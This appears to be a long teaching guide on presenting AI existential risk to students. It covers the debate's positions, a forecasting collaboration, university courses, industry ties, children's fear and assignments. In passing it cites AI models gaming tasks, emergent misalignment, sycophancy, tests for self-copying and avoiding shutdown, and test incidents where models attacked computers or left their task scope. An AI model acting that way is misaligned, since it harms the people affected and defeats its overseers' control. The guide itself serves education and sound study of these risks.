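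In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They presented this as the median outcome and did not try to give probabilities.

Kapoor and colleagues chart the various positions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, while those who take only the obstacles seriously tend to defend existing institutions against change. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They make the good point that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics belong in the same corner of the chart, because both groups focus on what AI will be able to do and pay little attention to the obstacles.

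The chart works well in class if students know who drew it. Kapoor and colleagues published it to announce their new nonprofit, STABL, and they placed themselves in the corner it presents as sensible. Students can test the chart by placing Christiano on it. He expects very fast progress, but he also spent a whole lecture on measures such as transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

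Other critics think speculation about future AI hides the power that companies have now. In March 2023, two days after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues published a reply. *Future Shock*, an article in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, summarises the reply. Gebru and her co-authors agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They listed harms the letter had left out, including exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power in a few hands.

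Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), three researchers with ties to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, made a related criticism in *AI going rogue?*, their review of the academic literature. They searched two databases in September 2024 and narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Almost none discussed what advanced AI would depend on, such as chips, investment and politics. Many of the papers calculated probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think makes speculation seem objective. They also argue that powerful companies promote stories about human-level AI to raise their value.

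The point about missing conditions is the most useful one for teaching. The power-grid story, for instance, depends heavily on whether the company keeps its engineers. The review is weaker as evidence about the current debate, because its search predates the incidents of 2026 and much writing on AI safety appears outside peer-reviewed journals. The review also says that ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Andreessen, a technology investor, had publicly ridiculed the idea in 2023. Students should check critics' claims as carefully as anyone else's.

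The table gives a question that students could put to each group.

| Position | What its supporters want | A hard question for them |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control is likely unless something changes (Christiano and Wiblin) | Slower development, shared standards and international coordination | Why would cheating on tasks grow into an attempt to take over? |
| Institutions and resilience matter most (Kapoor and colleagues) | Reformed institutions and many kinds of defence | What if the danger starts inside an AI company, before anyone else adopts the system? |
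| Speculation hides present power (Bareis and colleagues) | More attention to who builds AI and how people use it now | Which rules for present harms would also help if control began to fail? |

These positions overlap, and a student can agree with Christiano about training, with Kapoor and colleagues about resilience and with Gebru about concentrated power.

### An attempt to find the root of the disagreement

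In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views investigate a question together, to find out why informed people disagree so much about the risk. This was the project whose two groups ended at 0.12% and 20%. The table draws on the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and all figures below the first row are medians.

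| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 specialists | 11 specialists |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same estimate, eight weeks later | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
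| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The debate itself probably caused little of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also agreed that very capable AI will probably arrive this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

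Some of the disagreement was not specific to AI. The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several logical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

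Both groups looked for "cruxes", defined in this project as questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

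Older students can work through one of the Forecasting Research Institute's examples of a crux. A concerned person starts with a risk estimate of 25% and gives a question a 20% chance of being answered yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25, the same as the starting estimate. The two must match, because anyone who expects on average to be less worried after hearing the answer should already be less worried now. Students can write their own cruxes and use this sum to check that the numbers are consistent.

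The study was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed. It also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A future in which many people lived under the permanent control of AI systems would not necessarily count. The project would be worth repeating now, since the sceptics said demonstrations would change their minds and they have more to consider after the incidents of 2026.

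Researchers on other subjects don't always change their minds in adversarial collaborations either. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. So teachers shouldn't judge a discussion by whether students end up agreeing.

People who disagree about the probability may still agree about what to do. One sceptic in the AI project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is a 17-page journal version of the project that teachers can assign.

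### How two courses handled the disagreement

Barak's Harvard course, CS 2881r, opened by contrasting AI 2027 with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Jay and colleagues mention in their notes an aim not to be "too opinionated" about which risks matter most.

That was a fair start, but at least one student thought the rest of the course was one-sided. In the evaluations that Harvard (2025) collected, the student wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" even though much of that work is speculative. The student wanted arguments involving the whole class and more encouragement to question guest speakers. The course posted recordings of almost every meeting on YouTube, which the student thought would keep discussion from becoming too controversial. Another comment, possibly from the same person, complained that Barak kept mentioning critics of AI's climate impact but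 never let the class discuss the issue.

Of the 31 students who answered, 29 agreed that their classmates listened with open minds, and 27 of 29 felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. However, they may have felt comfortable partly because their classmates agreed with them. The course's roughly 70 students were selected from 274 applicants, partly for their interest in the subject.

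More than one student wanted more challenge. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, reports that a second survey, with 21 responses, showed a "reasonably strong desire" for more time to question speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims. Rinberg used ChatGPT to summarise the answers, so it is uncertain exactly how strong that desire was.

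At San Diego, Wang had only one lecture for existential threats. Wang told the class that they should hear both sides, had a student present "AI Doomer arguments", and then asked the other students whether they agreed. Students had to do the reasoning themselves, and the case for doom did not rest on the teacher's authority.

But the lecture plan gave only one side a prepared speaker and described that side with a word its opponents use. The lecture also began under the heading "(Over)reactions to AI boom", which hinted at an answer. Students had to say whether they agreed before Wang covered the research. According to its course page, UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) offers up to 5% bonus credit for a presentation, so a volunteer might not believe the case they present. Teachers who copy the format should tell the class this, or classmates may assume the presenter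 believes it.

Wang's later slides contain better discussion questions, such as whether AI can improve itself automatically and whether it can deceive. A teacher could start with those, have one student prepare each side, and leave the general question until last. Princeton's *COS 598A* gives students much more practice. Starting in the second week, it schedules two panels a week to debate papers, and these debates count for 35% of the grade.

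The Harvard course was better at choosing opposed readings, and the San Diego lecture was better at making students respond to an argument in the room. A teacher can easily do both and switch off the recording for the discussion.

### Ties to companies and funders

Barak works part-time at OpenAI while teaching at Harvard. The syllabus for his course *CS 2881R* (2025) discloses this as a potential conflict of interest and lists people students can contact about it, including some outside the course. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak writes that he tried to find a range of speakers but found it easier to get people from OpenAI.

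The published schedule names ten guest lecturers. Eight worked for AI companies (four for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind), and two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which specialise in AI safety. Barak was open about the conflict, and the speakers came from several competing organisations, but none was among the critics discussed above. Adding one of those critics would have improved the balance more than adding another company speaker.

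A reader commenting on *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* worried that courses with ties to OpenAI would dismiss the danger of self-improving AI systems. This seems unfair to the Harvard course, which spent a session on the subject and listed readings on both sides. Another commenter suggested that instructors with such ties should tell students that many reasonable people consider the companies' conduct irresponsible. That would be a useful addition to the syllabus note.

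Stanford's CS 153 has closer links with industry. The Stanford Daily's *500 and counting* (2026) describes a course for 500 students with speakers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Students don't find out in advance who is coming each week, which may be fun but prevents them from reading about a speaker's interests and preparing difficult questions. Announcing each name a week ahead would fix this.

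Funders can also influence what students hear. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff helped choose the concerned participants. After the Harvard course, a grantmaker at "cG" (apparently Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name) invited other universities to run the seminar and offered possible help with administrative costs. A university can accept such help and still teach the subject fairly, but it should tell students about the help.

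Gebru and her co-authors did not want decisions about AI left to the industry and to academics "financially beholden" to it. Yet people on every side have something to gain. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, although he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. Kapoor and colleagues have a new organisation to promote. Such an interest is a reason to check someone's claims, but it doesn't show whether the claims are wrong or in which direction. An OpenAI employee, for example, might have reasons to play down a danger or to exaggerate it.

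Teachers can add a short note to each reading that says who employs or funds the author and what the author might gain if readers agree. They should do the same for readings by critics.

### Whether teachers should state their own view

Teachers should say what is true on settled questions, but open questions are harder. Thomas Kelly, an American education scholar, argued in 1986 for "committed impartiality", in which teachers state their own view but make sure opposing views get a fair hearing. One advantage is that students can criticise a view the teacher has stated openly. If the teacher says nothing, students may still guess the teacher's view from jokes and tone of voice.

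The disadvantage is that students may give the teacher's opinion too much weight. One student, who had never believed that AI would soon take over and kill everyone, wrote in Harvard's evaluations that the course had "reaffirmed" this view and that it was great to see Barak hold a similar one. The student may well be right, but a popular professor's agreement is weak evidence for the view.

In England, the law also forbids schools to promote partisan political views and requires them to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views on political issues. Explaining how AI training rewards cheating is unlikely to breach these rules, but teachers should be careful about telling a class that Parliament ought to ban a technology.

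Teachers who can choose when to share their own view should probably wait until students have written down theirs. If asked then, a teacher could say, "I think a permanent loss of control is unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. I would worry more if newer models kept getting past safeguards that stopped older ones. You can argue against me and still get full marks." A teacher with a tie to an AI company or a safety funder should mention it in the first lesson, so that students can consider it when they judge the reading list.

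## Adjusting to age and dealing with fear

A teacher who says "I think a permanent loss of control is unlikely but serious enough to prepare for" can expect university students to argue back, but a nine-year-old may hear only that the teacher is preparing for something terrible. No published study seems to have tested how lessons on AI risk affect children of different ages, so teachers have to work from surveys, advice from practitioners, and research on two older fears, nuclear war and climate change.

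### How people reacted to the warnings

The main surveys of young people came before September 2026, and the results cited here are not about extinction. In February and March, Gallup asked 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 how AI made them feel. The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of, and angry about, artificial intelligence* reports that 42% said it made them anxious, about the same as a year earlier. Anger had risen 9 points to 31%, and hope had fallen 9 points to 18%. Respondents worried about their job prospects and their own thinking skills. In June, the Pew Research Center found that 55% of American adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 39% in 2024. According to Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 73% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

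Polls on extinction taken during the September warnings surveyed adults rather than pupils. In a Politico poll of 2,064 Americans, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Some pupils have therefore probably heard at home that the end is nearly certain, and others that the idea is nonsense. The subject has also become more politically divisive. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of American liberals and 44% of conservatives are concerned, whereas the two groups were almost level in 2023.

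The remaining evidence is anecdotal. *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report (Shammas, 2026), describes Molly Kinder reading the warnings on the way home from her children's school and stopping suddenly in the street. *Майките срещу AI*, a Bulgarian version of the report published by Vesti.bg, adds a mother from North Carolina who took a photograph of her 16-year-old daughter to meetings in Congress and cried at every one. It also quotes Julie Scelfo, founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, who would rather deal with the harms children suffer now. A journalist chose these parents for a story about fear, so their accounts can't show how common the fear is.

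Two therapists told CBS News that more of their clients were anxious about AI. The two students in the same report talked about privacy and how much people rely on AI, and neither mentioned extinction. A teacher who assumes a worried pupil has read headlines about extinction may well address the wrong fear.

### Advice for schools, and the evidence behind it

Bernard and McNall advise adults to first ask, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?" The child's real fear is often smaller and more specific than the news. They recommend helping the child name the feeling, giving a short answer suited to the child's age, and leaving the conversation open. They warn against saying "Don't worry about it" because the child may then stop bringing worries to that adult.

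This is sensible advice, but the column cites no studies, and McNall founded a company that provides programmes to schools. A little laboratory evidence suggests that naming emotions helps. In a 2007 brain-scanning study, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues found that 30 adults had less activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, when they named the emotion on a photographed face. That task is very different from calming a ten-year-old who has read about extinction. A better reason to ask first is that it takes almost no effort and helps the teacher find out which question to answer.

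One of the column's suggested answers needs changing because it tells children that some of the smartest people are worried, and "that's exactly why they're slowing down and adding more safety checks right now." Some companies have delayed some work, but development continues, and a child who later learns this could feel misled. An accurate answer would be "Some companies have slowed some of their work and added safety checks. People disagree about whether that is enough, and many of them are working on it."

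The therapists suggest reading less about AI and focusing on what you can control. For physical symptoms such as a tight chest, one of them recommends naming five things you can see, four you can feel, three you can hear, two you can smell and one you can taste. These are general tips for anxiety, and the report gives no evidence that they work for fears about AI. If a worry keeps disturbing a pupil's sleep, schoolwork or friendships, the teacher should involve the family and the school's counsellor rather than plan another lesson.

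### Nuclear war lessons in the 1980s

American schools faced a similar problem when fear of nuclear war grew in the early 1980s. The catastrophe had never happened, and experts disagreed about how to prevent it. Some teachers began teaching about it before much material had been published. *Mounting Concern Over Nuclear War Begins To Involve Nation's Schools* (DeAbreu, 1982) describes a Chicago class discussing where to put the morgue if a bomb hit the city. In Northfield, Massachusetts, seniors held hands in silence and imagined that the person opposite them would die in a nuclear war.

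The most disputed course was *Choices* (1983), ten lessons by the Union of Concerned Scientists for junior high school pupils, mostly aged 12 to 14. The National Education Association (NEA), the largest American teachers' union, published it. Both organisations favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons.

The most detailed account of the lessons comes from a hostile article, Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education*, which quotes many of the instructions. In the first lesson, students looked at a picture of a mushroom cloud, heard two accounts of the bombing of Hiroshima, and listed three or four things they had felt. Later they read about radiation sickness. In another exercise they could draw circles on a map of their city to show what a one-megaton bomb would do at each distance. The guide told teachers to admit their own fears so that students would admit theirs more freely.

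*Choices* also tried to give pupils hope, partly through a story called "The Hundredth Monkey". In the story, monkeys on a Japanese island learn one by one to wash sweet potatoes, until a hundredth monkey learns and the knowledge suddenly spreads from mind to mind. Monkeys really did copy one another's potato washing, but the sudden leap is a myth. The guide presented the story as science and told pupils that they might be the hundredth monkey. A 13-year-old who later looked up the story would have had good reason to doubt the rest of the course.

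In "Terrorizing Children", a 1985 article in *Commentary*, the psychologist Joseph Adelson and the education scholar Chester Finn attacked both lessons about nuclear war and the research behind them. A later *Commentary* article summarised their case, saying that most of the studies came from amateurs in survey work and that even the others combined poor methods with a political purpose. It added that the lessons might cause the fear they were supposed to treat. *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism*, on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, quotes *Commentary*'s description of such teaching as "gratuitous sadism". It also quotes letters from children aged 10 to 12 whose teachers had assigned a novel about nuclear war, including one that asked whether there was any way to avoid a war, "because I haven't gotten past 14 yet".

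President Reagan accused the NEA of trying to "brainwash" students, according to Time's *How to Anger the President*. The AFT, a rival union, criticised the NEA in a resolution for promoting curriculum guides with advocacy groups. Richard Gross, a Stanford expert on social studies teaching, told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that most of the materials opposed nuclear weapons and included little about deterrence.

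The best-known defender was Tony Wagner, president of Educators for Social Responsibility, which produced its own teaching guides. In *Controversy Over Nuclear Age Education* (Los Angeles Times, 1985), Wagner replied that children were already afraid and that the aim was to teach them "not what to think, but how to think". He believed pupils want the facts about nuclear weapons from about seventh or eighth grade (ages 12 to 14). With younger children, he thought teachers should answer questions but not introduce the subject.

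That is a good rule, but Wagner's organisation did not follow it. Commentary reports that one of its guides suggested asking seven- and eight-year-olds whether a war could end the world and whether that scared them. The critics were right on this point. They were less convincing when they suggested that children's fear was largely caused by activists, because the fear had started to rise before most of these courses existed.

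Some teachers found better ways to handle the disagreement. An Education Week article (1983) advised teachers to point out the bias in their materials and invite a speaker with contrasting views. The Los Angeles Times article *Teachers Prepare to Bring Nuclear Issues to Schools* describes a teachers' workshop with both Edward Teller, a physicist who defended nuclear power and missile defence, and a speaker from Educators for Social Responsibility on the programme.

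### What the studies of nuclear fear could show

*Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reviewed the research. Beardslee and John Mack, both Harvard psychiatrists, had run the first of the new studies, with 1,143 students between 1978 and 1980. Beardslee acknowledged that their sample was unsystematic and that the students knew what the researchers were interested in, because every question was about nuclear matters. Later studies were better designed.

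| Students | How researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Over 16,000 American high school seniors a year, 1976–1982 | How often they worried about various national problems | Boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7.2% to 31.2% |
| 913 Californians aged 11 to 19, 1983 | Rating 20 possible worries | 58% were worried or very worried, placing nuclear war third behind a parent's death and bad grades |
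| 356 high school juniors in the Chicago area, 1983–1984 | An open question about problems facing the world | About a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy |
| 6,851 Finns aged 12 to 18 | Naming their three main fears, in a health survey | 81% named war |

These studies leave little doubt that many young people worried about war, but the proportion varied with the question and the country, so a teacher could have learned very little from one percentage in one survey. The rise among American seniors also has more than one explanation. Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes* cited it while accusing the adults in the weapons debate of terrorising children. *Choices* can't have caused the rise, since the last of these surveys took place in spring 1982, a year before its publication, but news coverage and the freeze campaign might have.

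By 1986 no study had found that fear of nuclear war caused serious psychological harm, but no large study had looked for such harm. Mack had nevertheless written in the introduction to *Choices* that the nuclear threat had a "significantly adverse impact" on young people's emotional lives. It was also unclear whether lessons helped or hurt. Beardslee knew of one preliminary evaluation, which was positive, and asked for many more.

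Fear and helplessness did not always go together. The most worried Californians scored better on self-esteem and adjustment, had talked more with their parents about nuclear war, and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. In a Toronto survey of over a thousand students, those who felt fear almost daily thought they had more influence on politics, while those who reported no fear expressed the most helplessness. Talking may have helped, but confident children may also find it easier to talk and to admit that they worry.

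The psychiatrist Beardslee concluded that young people need systematic teaching over time, from adults they can question, because partial accounts are frightening. This was his judgement, not a tested result. If he was right, a ten-minute item on AI extinction at registration is an especially poor format because it leaves little time for questions.

### Climate worry and two kinds of hope

In the largest study of young people's climate worry, published in 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries, including India, Nigeria, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Just over half agreed that "humanity is doomed". Nearly half of those who had talked to others about climate change said that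 someone had ignored or dismissed them.

Climate worry was higher among people who thought their government was failing them, but the survey was taken at one moment, so it can't establish which came first. It used an online panel and included no diagnosis of anxiety and no questions about other worries for comparison. The campaign group Avaaz paid for it. The survey supports the claim that climate worry is common in many countries, but it does not show what a teacher should do.

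Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, has studied how young people cope with the worry. In 2012 she reported on questionnaires from 293 Swedish 12-year-olds and distinguished three ways of coping:

- Problem-focused coping means looking for things to do about climate change.
- De-emphasising means telling oneself that it isn't so serious.
- Meaning-focused coping means facing the problem while finding reasons for hope, such as trust in the people working on it.

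Children who relied more on problem-focused coping were more engaged with environmental issues, but they also had more negative feelings in everyday life, apparently because they worried more about the climate. Children who used more meaning-focused coping were also more engaged and were more satisfied with their lives. Among the children who relied most on problem-focused coping, those who also used meaning-focused coping had fewer negative feelings. Giving a class a list of actions may therefore not be enough to comfort them.

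In another 2012 article, on 723 teenagers and 381 young adults, Ojala distinguished constructive hope from hope based on denial. People with constructive hope did more for the environment, while those whose hope came from playing down the problem did less. A later study of more than 600 high school students found that constructive hope was more common among those who felt their teachers respected their negative emotions and talked about the future in a positive, solution-oriented way. This is the most useful finding here for teachers, but it is also a correlation, and hopeful students may see their teachers more favourably.

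These findings may not carry over to AI. Warming is measurable and already under way, and nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, whereas permanent loss of control over AI has never happened. A child worried about the climate can cycle to school or plant a tree, but there is no everyday equivalent for AI safety. It is also harder to recommend trusting the people working on the problem when many of them work for the companies building the systems. Children also use AI for homework, so the thing they fear may be on their own phone, and a pupil might wonder whether asking a chatbot for help makes extinction more likely. The safest things to borrow are probably the methods, such as asking about several worries at once and measuring students' feelings before and after a lesson.

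### When students decide the problem is hopeless

In *Failure Modes of Teaching AI Safety*, an instructor preparing to teach an AI safety course for the fourth time lists "Alignment feels like a lost cause" first among the things that can go wrong. Students may conclude that the problem is too hard and that researchers have too little time. This is a warning, since the instructor writes that the listed failures had mostly not happened in the course. In 1985 Sanford Gottlieb of United Campuses to Prevent Nuclear War, a campaign group, similarly warned that courses on nuclear war dwelt so much on blast and radiation that many students left feeling more powerless and depressed than when they arrived.

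The post suggests emphasising the work on alignment and governance, and how students could join it. Its author also planned to add a discussion of pausing AI development. This would help students who think nobody is trying, but it would do less for those who know about the research and think it will fail. A long list of projects could give the impression that they add up to a solution, and telling students they could do the work themselves can turn a course into recruitment.

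When a student says "we're all going to die anyway," it is better to examine the reasoning. The student has usually treated a scenario as a forecast, and has also assumed that no measure would reduce the risk, which means setting e to zero in the threshold rule. The teacher can ask what evidence supports that figure. The evidence that measures would help may be weak, but there is some for several of them. Even Paul Christiano's estimate of around 50% assumed that people would build AI as fast and as easily as they could.

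Teachers can describe real work without false reassurance by saying what people tried, what happened, and what remains unsolved. A teacher might say, "Researchers recreated an incident in which an AI model attacked real computers. The older model did harmful things in about 80% of the runs, and two newer ones did in about 30%. That's a real improvement, but 30% is still far too high, and nobody knows whether the same methods will work on much more capable systems." This gives students some hope without setting them up to be disillusioned by the news.

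Teachers should not tell students that "the experts have it under control" or that "they'll have fixed it by the time you grow up", because nobody knows whether either is true. They should be just as careful not to make a show of despair. A teacher who is worried can say so in one sentence, but students should not have to comfort their teacher.

### What to try at each age

The age boundaries here are a matter of judgement. Beardslee found no developmental research on nuclear fear in younger children, only anecdotal evidence that some under 11 were seriously worried. Research on AI fears is even newer.

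**Young children, up to about 11.** Teachers should not bring up extinction, but they should have an answer ready if a child does. After asking what the child has heard, a teacher might say, "Some people who build AI worry that one day it could become too powerful to control. Other experts don't think so. The AI we have now isn't going to end the world, and keeping it safe is a job for grown-ups." Planned lessons can cover AI products the children know. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) suggests asking how a product works, why its makers designed it that way, and how it makes the child feel. This advice rests on judgement, as did Wagner's similar rule for nuclear weapons. Teachers should be cautious because a frightening lesson could do harm, while children lose little by waiting a few years.

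**Adolescents of about 12 to 17** can study the argument itself in a full lesson, with at least a quarter of the time left for questions and a second lesson within the week. Ojala's research on climate change gives some support, though only by analogy, for taking their negative feelings seriously and looking at possible solutions. Carroll found that imagining an event can make it seem more likely, which is a reason to avoid exercises like the one in Northfield. Pupils learn more from tracing how a power company could lose control of its software than from picturing a classmate's death. Telling parents beforehand and letting pupils hand in questions anonymously are also sensible, though untested.

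**University students.** Adults who choose the subject can read the most pessimistic arguments in full. Hopelessness may be a bigger danger at university than in schools, because a course can spend weeks on how things go wrong before reaching any remedies. Spreading the remedies through the term would probably help, though this is a judgement based partly on warnings like Gottlieb's about courses on nuclear war. A short anonymous question halfway through, such as "Can anything people do now make much difference, and why?", would show whether students are losing hope while there is still time to change the course. Instructors should also watch for students who want to leave their degree or spend their savings because they expect the world to end soon. They should talk to these students privately about how uncertain the predicted dates are, and which decisions would be hard to reverse if the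 predictions are wrong.

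## Setting assignments and checking what students learned

Teachers can use an anonymous question halfway through a course to see whether students are losing hope. They need other questions to find out what students understand, and they have to mark the answers without rewarding students for being worried or calm.

### Reproducing a published result

Barak's Harvard course had students replicate research from the application onward. To apply, they recreated a finding known as emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. For the midterm, they recreated one of five suggested papers and added a small change, such as rewording the instructions or trying another model. For the final project, they could extend this work or take on an open question, and they produced a short paper and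 a poster.

Replication assignments suit this subject because students' marks don't depend on what they believe about AI risk. If the effect disappears on a second model, the students have found a limit of the original claim, which deserves as many marks as confirming it. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* notes that recreating a paper's main graph is hard for students but easy for staff to check.

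In Harvard's evaluations, one student wrote that their group hadn't known how closely its results had to match the original. A teacher can put the standard on the assignment sheet: "Your effect should point the same way as the original and be at least half as large. If not, you can still get full marks by explaining why."

AI agents are a bigger problem. The Harvard syllabus encouraged students to use AI as much as they could and raised expectations to match. Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, thought the added change made students do more than run a coding agent on existing code, but warned that better AI might also make this too easy. Agents have since become much better at long tasks. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a course whose students had to solve a code-breaking puzzle by prompting an AI system to write all the code. They handed in the complete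 logs and a reflection on where their intuition had helped the AI or led it into a dead end. A teacher who assigns a replication could add a five-minute conversation in which each student predicts what would happen if one condition changed.

Pupils who can't program can replicate simpler results. In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported that chatbots judge an argument more favorably when the user claims to like it. A class can submit the same argument 20 times, claiming to like it in half the requests, and compare the verdicts. They can then repeat the test with a different argument or chatbot.

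### Stating the other side and correcting the news

Some assignments unintentionally reward one conclusion. The course with the code-breaking puzzle opens with *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is an AI system that makes paperclips at any cost. Students then write two or three pages connecting the game to five ideas, including the claim that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources. But the game's rules make that claim true, so playing it can't test the claim. It would help to also ask students which of the game's assumptions may be false of real AI systems.

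A more direct remedy is to have students summarize a view they reject in terms its supporters would accept. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of this in 2011, in which judges try to tell real supporters from people imitating them. In class, each student can write half a page for each side of "Will people lose control of AI?", and classmates guess which side the writer believes. A summary that begins "People who panic about AI think…" fails because supporters wouldn't describe themselves that way. If nobody in the class holds one of the views, the teacher can compare the summary with something Soares or Narayanan has written.

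Students can also rewrite an overconfident news report. September's headline "More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'" omits who made the estimate and what period it covered. A student might change it to the longer and duller "Anthropic researcher puts risk of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, but says current models are not the threat."

The class should also correct overconfident reassurance. Students could rewrite an invented headline such as "AI takeover is impossible, say scientists" as "Some scientists doubt AI could take over, but nobody has ruled it out." They should lose marks for adding unwarranted doubt, for instance by writing that Claude models "allegedly" entered outside companies' systems.

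### Essays and how to mark them

Ann Michaelsen's *Lesson Plan* (2025) is a good starting point for schools. Students first annotate a *Guardian* article that compares AI with the first nuclear test, marking the historical analogies and the language that creates urgency or scepticism. They then compare how several sources present the subject and choose one of two essay questions. The first is whether the law should require AI companies to work out the existential risks of their systems and publish the results. The second is whether fear of AI escaping human control is justified or a barrier to innovation.

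The first question is better because students have to ask whether anyone can calculate such a risk. The second offers a false choice, since a fear can be justified and still slow innovation. Both essays must include at least one counterargument, but a student can meet that requirement with a weak one. Michaelsen names Max Tegmark, a physicist who warns about AI, but refers to the other side only as "AI skeptics". Teachers should add a reading by a named critic and ask for the strongest counterargument the student can find.

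A short marking scheme for the first question could give no marks for the conclusion. Both of these invented answers say yes.

**Strong answer:** "Yes, as long as they publish the evidence behind the number. Nobody can calculate this risk the way an engineer calculates the load on a bridge, because the event has never happened, but companies do have test results, such as how often a model left the scope of its task. The best objection is that a company could pick a low number to look safe, but publishing the tests would let outsiders challenge it. I would change my mind if the estimates turned out to be useless."

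**Weak answer:** "Yes, because experts say there is a 10% chance AI will kill everyone. AI has already escaped and attacked companies, so it is only a matter of time. Some people say rules slow innovation, but they only care about money. Companies must tell the truth before it is too late."

| What earns marks | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| States facts and estimates accurately (2) | 2 | 0 |
| Separates what has happened from what might happen (3) | 3 | 0 |
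| Gives a serious opposing argument and answers it (3) | 3 | 1 |
| Says what evidence would change the answer (2) | 1 | 0 |
| **Total (10)** | **9** | **1** |

The weak answer presents one researcher's estimate as the view of "experts" and treats attacks during tests as the start of an unstoppable escape. It gets one mark for mentioning a real objection, though it responds to that objection by attacking people's motives. The strong answer loses a mark because "useless" is too vague to check.

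Teachers can test their own marking by rewriting the strong answer to argue for "no" with equally good reasons, then marking one version themselves and asking a colleague to mark the other. The two marks should be about the same.

The University of Texas course, which has grown to three credits, uses a longer format for students who don't program. In a second paper, *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society*, Xu, Procko and colleagues (2026) describe a final report of three to five pages in which each student examines an AI product using at least six sources, assesses one serious risk in depth and proposes ways to reduce it. However, the schedule lists no major assignment for the week on alignment and existential threats, so a student could do well in the course without showing much understanding of those topics.

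### What course ratings leave unknown

Most courses on AI safety judge their success by asking students. In the Japanese course that Tan and colleagues built, 19 of the 35 students answered the final survey, and 16 of those 19 said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal for ethics and safety reasoning. Since 16 students did not answer, the share for the whole class could be anywhere from 46% to 91%. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to reply. They did not test students before and after the course or have anyone mark the final reports blind, but they plan to add such checks.

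The Harvard course's overall rating was 4.43 out of 5, compared with a department average of 3.99, but only 35 of 65 students gave one. If the other 30 had all chosen 3, or "good", the average would have been 3.77. The 3 is a guess, and the department's average is missing answers too, but the comparison is much less reliable than it looks.

Students are poor judges of how much they have learned, so getting everyone to reply would not solve the main problem. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly divided physics students at Harvard into two groups. In one class, the first group heard a polished lecture while the second worked on the same problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. In the next class, the groups swapped methods. After each class, students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test.

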